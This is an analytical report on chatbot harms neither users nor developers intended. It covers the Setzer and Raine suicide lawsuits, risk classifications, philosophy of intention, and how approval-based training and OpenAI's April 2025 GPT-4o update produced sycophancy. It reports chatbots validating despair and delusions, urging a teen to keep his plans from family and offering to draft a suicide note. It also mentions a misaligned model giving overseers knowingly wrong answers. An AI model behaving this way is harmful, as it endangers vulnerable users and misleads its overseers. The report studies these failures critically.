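# Chatbot harms to users that neither the user nor the developer intended

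## The cases and the categories they are measured against

People talk to chatbots about schoolwork, illness, money and love. Some have been harmed by long conversations in which a chatbot agreed with their delusions, deepened their despair or encouraged self-harm. The users' own messages drove these conversations, but in the central cases harm was sought neither by the users nor by the developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model or offers the chatbot product. Writers on AI risk have usually sorted harms by who intended them, but nobody seems to have intended these.

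The suicides of two teenagers did much to draw public attention to the subject. Almost everything publicly known about their conversations with chatbots comes from the families who sued the companies and from their lawyers, so it consists of allegations and of extracts that one side chose. Suicide does not have a single cause, and outsiders cannot tell from either record what part the chatbot played.

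### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for talking with "Characters", chatbots that play a fictional hero, a celebrity or a teacher. Users can also create their own with a name and a description. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that the company markets the app as "AI that feels alive". Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. The fullest account of what followed is in the *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which let much of his mother's lawsuit go forward. A judge at that stage has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the *Order* summarizes the mother's account.

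Setzer talked with many Characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one playing Queen Daenerys Targaryen. He asked for company and romance within a shared story, and wrote under invented names from her royal house. In one exchange, he told the Daenerys Character that his world was cruel and he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living so he could get back to her. The Character promised not to hurt itself either, then asked him to stay faithful. His mother alleges that he was addicted to the app within a couple of months. He left the school basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, attributed his problems to social media.

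In late February 2024, a 14-year-old boy's parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and wrote to the chatbot character again. He promised to come home to it, and it asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come right now, it urged him to. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

Within the story, the Character's last line is an ordinary thing for a distant lover to write, but it reads very differently given that the boy, according to his mother, had already confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never answered those confidences by saying that it was not human and that he needed a person's help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. She also said that the company had kept her from seeing her son's final messages, saying they were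 trade secrets. The published extracts are therefore a small, selected part of about ten months of conversation.

The company has publicly described its intentions. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reproduces an October 2024 statement in which it offered its condolences and wrote that it took users' safety "very seriously". It also announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention line when the system detected certain keywords. Two months later it introduced a separate model for teenagers. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) quotes the company's goal of steering the model "away from certain responses or interactions". Futurism reports that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, has said the app clearly labels itself as role-play and entertainment so that users will not mistake a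 Character for an actual companion. This is hard to reconcile with Garcia's allegation that many Characters insisted they were real people when users asked.

In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected it to lose about a tenth of its 20 million users as a result. The company explained that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It was reporting other people's questions and conceded nothing about Setzer, but the phrase describes a possible harm that filters would not prevent even if they all worked.

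Garcia takes a much harsher view of the company's intentions. She testified that the developers "knew exactly what they were doing" and built the product to hook children. But she says their motive was market share, with her son's life as "collateral damage". She accuses them of recklessness and does not claim that anyone wanted the boy to die. In January 2026, Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (*Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not immediately available. A settlement ends the case without a trial or a finding on which of these accounts is right.

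### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for homework. His parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, give this account in their *First Amended Complaint*, which draws on his chat records. In September 2024 he asked about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. In October he used it to work through California's driving rules. He also asked which universities were hard to get into and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine.

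In late autumn he asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. It explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings further. He wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing. When he wrote that life had no meaning, ChatGPT told him which schools of philosophy held similar views and added that people can still choose how to live. He answered that he lived for his family. Each of ChatGPT's replies is unremarkable on its own, and a reader might call some of them kind. The lawyers object that ChatGPT never broke off the conversation or sent him to a mental health professional.

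The allegations then become much more serious. Raine told the chatbot that the thought of suicide calmed him, and it replied that many anxious people find solace in such thoughts. When he said he was close only to it and to his brother, it suggested that his brother knew only what Raine chose to show him, while it had seen everything. His parents allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about methods of suicide. When he wrote about letting his family find out what he was planning, it urged him to keep this between himself and the chatbot, and near the end it offered to draft a suicide note. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025.

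In the public extracts, Setzer asked for affection, but Raine at some point sought information about ways to take his own life, according to the lawsuit as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2025). Raine's case is therefore a less clear example of a harm that the user did not intend, even if nothing in his first months with ChatGPT pointed toward suicide.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was saddened by the death. OpenAI's written instructions to the model, which the Raines' lawyers quote, are better evidence of what it intended the model to do. In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the model at issue in the suit, OpenAI told its chatbot to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" when they talked of suicide, and not to "change or quit the conversation".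 It also told the chatbot to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025, according to the lawyers, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations and to try to prevent imminent harm.

The lawyers call the May instruction an unresolvable contradiction because the model had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. They allege that OpenAI dropped its earlier practice of flat refusal to keep users engaged, and that the death was the predictable result of design choices, not a glitch. The quoted words alone do not prove that motive, since a developer could also tell a chatbot to stay in the conversation for fear that a curt refusal might harm someone in distress. But the instructions do show that OpenAI expected users to bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and, on paper, wanted the model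 not to make those thoughts worse.

### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer sets those numbers by training the model to repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a quarrel or a love scene, but it does not yet respond to people as a chatbot would.

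The developer then shows the model many examples of a request followed by a good response, and adjusts the model's parameters until its continuations resemble those responses. This teaches the model to follow requests.

The next stage is training on preferences. People, or models standing in for them, compare two or more candidate replies to the same message and mark the best one. The developer uses many such judgements to train a scoring program that predicts which reply a person would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Because pleasing replies are among those that score well, this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. This can happen without any engineer writing a rule that tells the model to please.

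The model's parameters stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, but the text it works from changes. For every reply, the software feeds it the conversation so far (or as much of it as fits), the developer's instructions, which the user does not see, and, in some products, stored notes about earlier chats. A Character's description on Character.AI is included in much the same way. So when a user has spent weeks writing in the voice of a lovesick prince, or writing about emptiness, that material becomes part of the text the model continues. In this sense the user's requests steer the conversation even if the user never asks for anything harmful.

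The developer also decides what counts as serving the user. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list among the possible causes of harm a design that gives people what they want in the moment and neglects what they want for themselves on reflection. They compare this to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but is trying to quit. They list misaligned training goals separately, such as optimising a chatbot for engagement, which the developers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce did explicitly. The paper is conceptual and proposes causal links for others to test, without measuring them.

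### Assistants, companions and delusions

ChatGPT is a general assistant that OpenAI offers for any task that can be done through text, and talking about loneliness is one of its thousands of uses. Companies sell companion products for the relationship, or at least a simulation of one. AFP's *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures* (2024) describes AI companions as chatbots designed to provide conversation, entertainment and emotional support through human-like interaction. Character.AI's design fits that description. According to Garcia, its Characters stammer, write "Uhm", and display the moving dots that messaging apps use to show that someone is typing.

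But a product's label does not determine how a person uses it. Knox and colleagues count as an AI companion any system that provides companionship to a human, whatever its designer intended, and they point out that people turn to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for social and therapeutic support. It is sensible to adopt part of this definition and call a chatbot a companion chatbot when a developer built it, or a person uses it, mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. By that test, ChatGPT was an assistant for Adam Raine in September 2024 and, if the complaint is accurate, had become a companion by the winter, although he was still using the same product. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

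Neither boy's story centers on a delusion, a false belief held with conviction despite clear evidence against it, but other cases do. Duffy notes that in 2025 users and mental health experts began to warn that AI tools were contributing to delusions or isolation among adults. Suppose a man comes to believe that he has found a formula that overturns physics. A friend would probably ask him to show it to a physicist. A sycophantic chatbot praises the formula, he enlarges the claim, and the next reply builds on the enlarged version. This is a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce and extend a false belief turn by turn. Despair can grow in a similar way without any factual error for the chatbot to correct, because "life is pointless" is not a claim that one can look up.

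A claim that a chatbot harmed someone implies a comparison, which Knox and colleagues make explicit. They count a person as harmed if he or she is worse off overall than without the companion, or than with one designed more responsibly. Garcia relies heavily on the second comparison in her testimony, arguing that safeguards and crisis protocols would have saved her son. Although nobody can observe how the boy's year would have gone without the app, courts and researchers can examine her claim by asking what a different reply or an alert to a parent would probably have changed.

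### Accident, misuse and structural risk

People who study the risks of AI have long divided them into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes this as the prevailing approach of the time. Misuse risks involve people using AI "in an unethical manner", most clearly when they act from malice, as when somebody makes a fake video to disrupt an election. Accident risks involve "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways", such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing. Some writers object to the word "accident" because it can seem to excuse negligence. This objection comes up in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online essay about existential risk.

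Classifying a harm as misuse or as an accident affects how people try to prevent it. If it is misuse, they focus on the wrongdoer and try to change that person's motives or keep the technology out of their hands. If it is an accident, they focus on the engineer, who should have been more careful or more competent, and on the system, which needs to be easier to inspect and less likely to fail in new circumstances.

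Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both approaches stop at the last link of the causal chain. They wanted analysts to also look at the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI, which they called the structural perspective. Their test is to imagine changing one agent's behaviour. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask what made an avalanche's slope so steep than what set the avalanche off.

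AI can change the situation in which people act. For instance, it could make a nuclear power doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, so that it feels pressed to escalate early in a crisis. The situation can also change how people build AI, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 shows. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The families' lawsuits also allege commercial causes. The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to compete with Google, and Garcia speaks of a reckless race for profit.

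Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single actor at fault. Almost every harm has some structural cause, and reserving the term for risks in which such causes are especially important leaves its boundary vague, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum essay, acknowledges.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a finer scheme. It keeps misuse and structural risk but divides most of what earlier writers called accidents into misalignment and mistakes, depending on whether the AI system knew what it was doing. It also gives each area a "key driver".

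| Area | Definition in Shah and colleagues | Key driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone using the system "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", contrary to the developer's intent | "The user is an adversary" |
| Misalignment | The AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | "The AI is an adversary" |
| Mistakes | The AI system "produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", without knowing that they would have harmful consequences, which the developer did not intend | "Real world is complex" |
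| Structural risks | "Harms arising from multi-agent dynamics" among several people, organisations or AI systems, which a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented | "Incentives, culture, etc." |

Their example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. A misaligned system might give its overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong. A system that runs a power grid makes a mistake when it overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. For structural risks, the web summary *Risk Areas* has an example close to the present subject, AI-generated entertainment and companions that distort genuine relationships. (The same list also stands under mistakes there, probably through a slip in copying.)

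This scheme depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They include a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, and one whose training has taught it to believe that some harmful action is good. A model can therefore count as misaligned without plotting anything.

Shah and colleagues wrote about harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, though they state that their four areas apply to harms from AI in general. They say the areas are not a proper classification, because one event can belong to several areas and some events may belong to none. Each area groups together harms that can be reduced by similar measures. To counter misuse, they propose training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for people seeking dangerous capabilities and restricting access. To prevent mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing,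 staged release and a separate check on the system's actions. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly supply. How one categorizes a user's death therefore affects what one asks the developer to do about it.

The two boys' cases are hard to classify as either misuse or accidents. Setzer role-played a love story with the Character, writing the prince's part. Raine asked ChatGPT about chemistry, then numbness, then dying, and, if the complaint is right, it kept answering. In both cases the user gave instructions and the chatbot broadly followed them, as in misuse. But misuse involves an adversary, and it is hard to see one in a lonely 14-year-old talking to a fictional queen, or in a company whose written rules told its model not to encourage self-harm. In that respect the cases resemble accidents, but each chatbot was doing much of what its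 developer had trained it to do.

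## What it means that neither side intended the harm

Nobody appears to have intended the deaths of Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. But an unintended harm may be one that a company never foresaw, or one that it recognized as a danger and accepted. A user may also ask for something without intending its effect on her. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have drawn useful distinctions between these attitudes, mostly using cases of poisoning and bombing.

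### Aims, means and side effects

Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that a person acts intentionally when it makes sense to ask her "Why?" and expect a reason for acting. The question does not apply if she can truthfully answer that she did not know she was doing it. The same action can be described in many ways, and a person may know what she is doing under only some of those descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man without knowing the man was his father, and so struck his father unintentionally. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot that it alone understands him intends to confide in it. If his message also makes the next reply more possessive, and he grows more isolated, he has helped cause his isolation without intending to.

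It is harder to call a harm unintended when the person who caused it knew it would happen. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house knowing that it will poison the people inside. He says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By her criterion, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional, because it gives no reason for poisoning anyone. But she then asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so, and the same doubt applies to a company that says it takes safety seriously.

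The legal philosopher R. A. Duff proposes a test of intention that relies less on what people say. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, he asks whether the action would have failed, at least in part, if the effect had not occurred. He discusses a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett needed a hole in the wall, and his plan would have gone no worse if everyone had survived. On this test he did not intend to kill, though a court convicted him of murder. The test covers means as well as ends. A robber who ties up a guard may feel sorry for him, but he intends to tie him up because the robbery depends on it.

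People do not use the word so strictly. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who starts a program purely for profit, knowing that it will have a side effect he doesn't care about. When the side effect was harm to the environment, 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the program helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Duff can explain part of the difference. He thinks that people bring about a foreseen effect "intentionally" if it gave them a reason not to act, even though they did not intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* raises the possibility that people disapprove first, and that their disapproval affects how they describe the act.

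People may call a chatbot harm intentional because they are angry with the company. A clearer definition is that a person intends a harm only if it is their goal or a means to their goal. This narrow definition does not settle how much the person foresaw or how much blame they deserve.

### Four attitudes to a harm

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that has influenced criminal law across the United States, separates four kinds of culpability. A person acts purposely if causing the result is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that the result is "practically certain". He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls grossly short of what is expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person.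 The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that uses child labor. She acts knowingly because she is practically certain that the blast will kill the night guard, though she would prefer not to injure him.

The Code's four grades apply to crimes, and a user who comes to harm has usually not committed one. The grades are still a convenient scale for describing the attitudes of both the user and the developer.

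| Attitude to the harm | Term in the Code | A developer's example | A user's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at it, as an end or a means | Purposely | Builds a chatbot to drive people to despair | Uses a chatbot to plan an injury |
| Does not aim at it but sees that it is practically certain | Knowingly | Keeps a feature although it is sure to make some users ill | Talks through the night, certain that exhaustion will follow |
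| Sees a serious risk and goes ahead | Recklessly | Releases a chatbot that endorsed delusions in tests | Notices that the talks make her feel worse and carries on |
| Fails to see a risk that he or she should have seen | Negligently | Never tests a long conversation | Acts on a strange answer without a second thought |

The user and the developer can fall into different categories of intent, and a user may fit none of them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University, also separates the developer's intentions from the user's. It counts cases in which people misuse a system without knowing it as unintentional, and adds that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time.

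Garcia accuses Character.AI of recklessness, which would put the company in the third row. If she means that its developers knew about the harm itself and not just the design, her account would put the company in the second row.

A company is harder to place on the scale than a person is. The Code's "person" includes a corporation where relevant, but one engineer may have seen the worrying figures while the manager who kept the feature never did. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, points out that what a corporation knows also matters for recklessness, since a reckless actor disregards a known risk. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. A company that strongly suspects that a user is a child could therefore hardly plead ignorance just because it had declined to check.

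The scale also measures belief, not concern. Simons (2014) explains in *Culpable Indifference* that "knowingly" is shorthand for a belief that turns out to be true. Two executives who expect the same harm therefore belong in the same row, even if one is anguished about it and the other is indifferent.

### What a user requests, wants and would endorse

A user's request may differ from what she wants, and both may differ from what she would endorse on reflection. Suppose a woman who has just lost her job asks a chatbot to agree that her friends despise her. She may want comfort, or to hear that she is wrong, and a month later she would probably be glad to have kept her friends. A chatbot that agrees with her does what she asked but fails her in the other two respects. The smoker in Knox and colleagues' comparison has a similar conflict.

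A person with a delusion does not see this conflict. A man who believes that his neighbors are spying on him thinks he is gathering evidence about a real threat, so he does not intend his delusion to grow, however often he asks for confirmation. Someone in despair, by contrast, may notice that every late-night conversation leaves her feeling worse and still go back, which looks more like recklessness toward herself.

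An appeal to what someone would endorse on reflection can easily become an excuse for overruling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to doctors who assume that a dying patient would welcome an earlier death, calling the assumption "unduly paternalistic" because it ignores the patient's own view. A critic of companion chatbots could make a similar mistake by deciding that a lonely adult doesn't really want his romance with a fictional character. The relevant judgement is the one the user would make when calm and informed. When nobody can guess that judgement confidently, the user's request should carry more weight. Guessing is much easier in the gravest cases, since hardly anyone would later be glad that a chatbot had encouraged their delusion.

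### Whether a suicidal person intends a harm

A user who asks for help to die may seem to intend the harm, since she chooses death as a means of ending her suffering and a person intends her means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that she intends only to end her suffering shows just that she does not seek death for its own sake. By Duff's test, she also intends her death if her plan would fail were she to live.

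A user who asks a chatbot about dying may not regard survival as a failure. She may hope that somebody will notice and stop her, or she may not have decided anything yet. According to the complaint, Raine wrote about letting his family find out what he was planning. That is hard to reconcile with a settled intention to die, although nobody can tell from a few lines what he wanted.

A suicidal thought does not prove that a person intended to die. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe* describes a climber who has a momentary suicidal impulse, which shocks him so badly that he loses his grip and falls by accident.

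A separate argument is that illness or youth can weaken a person's capacity to weigh a decision without removing the intention. A 14-year-old can fully intend to run away from home, but adults will not feel bound to respect that choice. On this view, a suicidal user may well intend to die, but that intention does not have the authority of a considered decision.

Someone who gives more weight to autonomy will answer that adults in distress should still be treated as adults, and that treating every dark wish as a symptom means not listening to them. Medical practice partly supports this view, since doctors respect a dying patient's refusal of life-prolonging treatment. But the cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses involve terminal illness, and a doctor can talk with the patient or with someone who speaks for the patient. A late-night chat usually involves neither a terminal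 illness nor a conversation of that kind. It seems, then, that some suicidal users intend their own deaths, while many requests fall short of that intention. Even users who firmly intend to die are not adversaries, because they are the ones in danger.

### The class and six test cases

A harm belongs to the class when it meets four conditions:

- It befalls the user.
- It comes at least partly through replies that followed the user's lead, taking up a belief, mood or story that the user brought to the conversation.
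- The user was not aiming at the harm, as an end or a means, when writing the messages that drew those replies.
- The developer was not aiming at it either.

A harm can meet the definition even if someone foresaw it. A harm that a developer recklessly allowed still counts as unintended, and the developer bears whatever blame recklessness deserves. Six short invented cases test the definition.

1. **The watched man.** A man asks whether his neighbors are plotting against him. The chatbot agrees that they are, and he stops leaving his apartment.
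2. **The invitation.** A woman in despair role-plays a romance with a companion chatbot, which invites her to come and join it. She takes this as a call to die and attempts suicide.
3. **The novel.** A man who wants to die asks for dangerous information and says that it is for a novel. The chatbot supplies it, and he harms himself.
4. **The swollen leg.** A woman asks whether she should see a doctor about a swollen leg. The chatbot says no, which is simply wrong, and she becomes seriously ill.
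5. **The retained feature.** A developer learns that a feature deepens users' dependence and keeps it because it retains users.
6. **The attack.** A chatbot affirms a man's false belief that a colleague means to kill him, and he attacks the colleague.

Neither side intended the harm to the man who feared he was being watched (case 1). He was not trying to become more deluded. He asked a question, and a true answer would have helped him, but the chatbot went along with his fear. The developer may have been negligent if it never tested for such replies, or reckless if it saw them in tests and released the chatbot anyway. Either way, it did not intend the harm, because its aims did not depend on his staying at home.

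The swollen leg (case 4) also involves a wrong answer that nobody wanted, but it falls outside the scope of this report because the error didn't depend on who was asking. Anyone with a swollen leg would have got the same bad advice, whereas a user with no fear of his neighbors might well have got a more sensible answer about them. The woman requested, wanted and would endorse a correct answer, and the chatbot failed to give one. If she had insisted for an hour that her leg was fine until the chatbot gave in, the case would be within scope.

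The invitation (case 2) counts as unintended harm, although the woman may have intended to die by the time she acted. She was seeking a love story when she wrote the messages that led to the invitation, and the harm includes how the conversation changed her intentions. Setzer's case, on his mother's account, is similar, but he had already confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, so it is harder to tell what he was seeking in any given message.

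The novel (case 3) is borderline and probably falls outside the definition. The man wanted to die before he wrote, and he invented a story to get information that he expected the chatbot to withhold. If his aim was firm, the harm fails the third condition. The disguise suggests a firm aim but doesn't establish one, because people also hide suicidal thoughts out of shame. If he was ambivalent, or hoped that the chatbot would see through the story, his case is much closer to that of the watched man. The developer can't easily tell whether his aim was firm, because the request reads the same either way.

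In the attack (case 6), the harm to the attacker falls within this report's scope for the same reasons as the harm to the watched man. The colleague's injuries fall outside it because he was not the user and the attacker intended them. The attacker may have thought he was defending himself. If so, like Oedipus, he knew he was striking a man but did not know the most important fact, which here was that the man was innocent. His mistake may reduce his guilt. But the colleague made no request and took no part in the conversation, so the distinction between what a user requests and what he would endorse does not help explain why the colleague was harmed.

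Why users stay determines whether the retained feature (case 5) belongs in the class. Suppose the feature lets the chatbot remember earlier chats. If people come back because this saves them time, their dependence is a side effect and stays in the class. If they come back because they feel unable to stop, the feature would lose its purpose without their dependence. By Duff's test the developer then intends the dependence, so it falls outside the class.

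Some effects are too close to an aim for anyone to call them unintended, though philosophers have not agreed on how close is too close. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, ridicules the excuse of imagined explorers who use dynamite on a companion stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, then say they only wanted to blast him out. A developer might similarly say that it wanted people to return but never wanted them to be dependent, yet being unable to stop returning seems very close to dependence. A death that follows months of dependence is much further from the aim, and the developer's plan could succeed without it. The same feature can therefore cause one harm that falls outside the class of harms neither side intended and another that falls inside it, which makes this case borderline as well.

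### Harm that a developer foresees at scale

A developer with millions of users may know that somebody will come to harm, even if it doesn't know who, and it is then unclear whether the developer can claim not to intend that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some behavior of the chatbot adds a one-in-a-million chance of grave harm for each of 10 million users. The expected number of people harmed is 10. If the users' risks are independent, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the behavior is almost certain to harm someone. A developer that knew these numbers would arguably cause the harm knowingly in the Code's sense.

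The developer would still not intend the harm. Its plan would succeed just as well, and probably better, if all 10 million users were unharmed. Foot mentions that a country may raise its level of education even though it can predict from statistics that suicides will rise. Hardly anyone would say that its government intends those deaths, or that it should close the schools. The objection therefore fails as a claim about intention, because being certain how many people will be harmed does not make harming them part of anyone's purpose.

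Not intending a harm is a weak excuse for knowingly causing it. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create demand for graves. Only the gravediggers needed people to die, but Foot calls both groups murderers, because earning a living cannot justify knowingly killing innocent people. *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, in First Things, recalls that Anscombe complained of "double-think about double-effect", even though she thought the distinction between intended and foreseen effects was essential.

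The doctrine of double effect excuses only some unintended harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its traditional form permits an act with a bad side effect only if the act itself is good or neutral, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the harm. Plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. A doctor who gives a lethal dose to a patient with kidney stones can't defend himself by saying he intended only to relieve pain.

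A companion chatbot might comfort many lonely people and predictably harm a few. Its developer could meet the first three conditions, because offering company is decent and the comfort does not come from the harm to others. The exception is a developer whose income depends on making people dependent, as in the retained feature. Otherwise, the defence would depend on whether the comfort is worth the harm and whether the developer has done enough to reduce the harm. The philosopher Michael Walzer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that agents must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce such harm. For a developer, this would often mean giving up revenue. Character.AI accepted such a loss when it barred minors from open-ended chat, though only after the lawsuits had begun.

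Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect is more demanding. It requires a greater benefit to justify harm that comes to people because the agent deliberately involves them in something for his own purposes than to justify harm that reaches them from outside. This holds even when the agent has no use for the harm itself. A chatbot company seems to fit Quinn's description if it earns more the longer people talk and those long conversations harm some of them. Its business depends on drawing users in, while a factory's business does not depend on the bystanders its smoke reaches. Users also choose to talk and often benefit from it, which counts in the company's favor as long as the people who are comforted are not simply different people from those who are harmed.

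Some writers think scale makes executives worse than ordinary killers. BioEdge (2024) reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls for criminal penalties for executives who do not intend deaths but raise the risk of harm for vast numbers of people. Arkush and Braman (2024) ask whether fossil fuel companies should face homicide charges, given what they had long known about the lethal effects of climate change.

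That argument relies heavily on long awareness of the harm, and there is less public evidence of such awareness among chatbot developers. OpenAI's instructions about suicidal users do not show that it expected the chatbot to make those users worse, or how often it expected this to happen. If its records did show this, the company could still say it never intended the harm, but it would have to explain why it had not changed the product.

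## How ordinary requests can lead to harm

The usual explanation of a delusional spiral is that training on people's approval makes a model agreeable, so it affirms and amplifies the belief or mood that a user brings. The user then returns with more conviction, and the chatbot continues the growing story while the user loses touch with friends and relatives who might have objected. Experiments support some of these steps, but the complete sequence is still a hypothesis.

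### Why approval rewards agreement

Preference training picks up the habits of the people whose judgements it uses. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) lists three of these habits: favoring information that supports what one already believes (confirmation bias), reasoning toward comforting conclusions (motivated reasoning) and seeking out people like oneself (homophily).

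Dohnány and colleagues call the resulting sycophancy a proxy failure. A developer wants replies that are accurate, relevant, fair and kind, but can't easily reduce those qualities to a number, so it trains the model on user ratings as a proxy. Training then pushes the model toward replies that earn high ratings, even when those replies don't meet the developer's goal. Universities have the same problem when they use citation counts to measure intellectual contribution. A rating given within seconds also can't measure whether the user would endorse the reply on reflection.

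Trying to make a model kinder can have a similar effect. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots trained for empathy were more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give false information and confirm users' mistakes. Models also tend to back down when a user objects, so a person who dislikes an honest reply can often get a different one by complaining.

Researchers have documented sycophancy in many models, but its cause is less certain. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), treats human feedback as a hypothesized cause. Some of the best public evidence for this hypothesis comes from a mistake that OpenAI made and then described at length.

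### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful ideas.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had tried to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on May 2 and explains how the company updates its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the first post "relatively thin" and was delighted with the second.

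In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's replies on several reward signals at once. These might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal carries. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably pushed the model further toward agreement.

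An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, so training favors it even though nobody decided that flattery is good.

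OpenAI had checked the update before release. Results from its standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In-house experts also spent time talking to the model, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured either.

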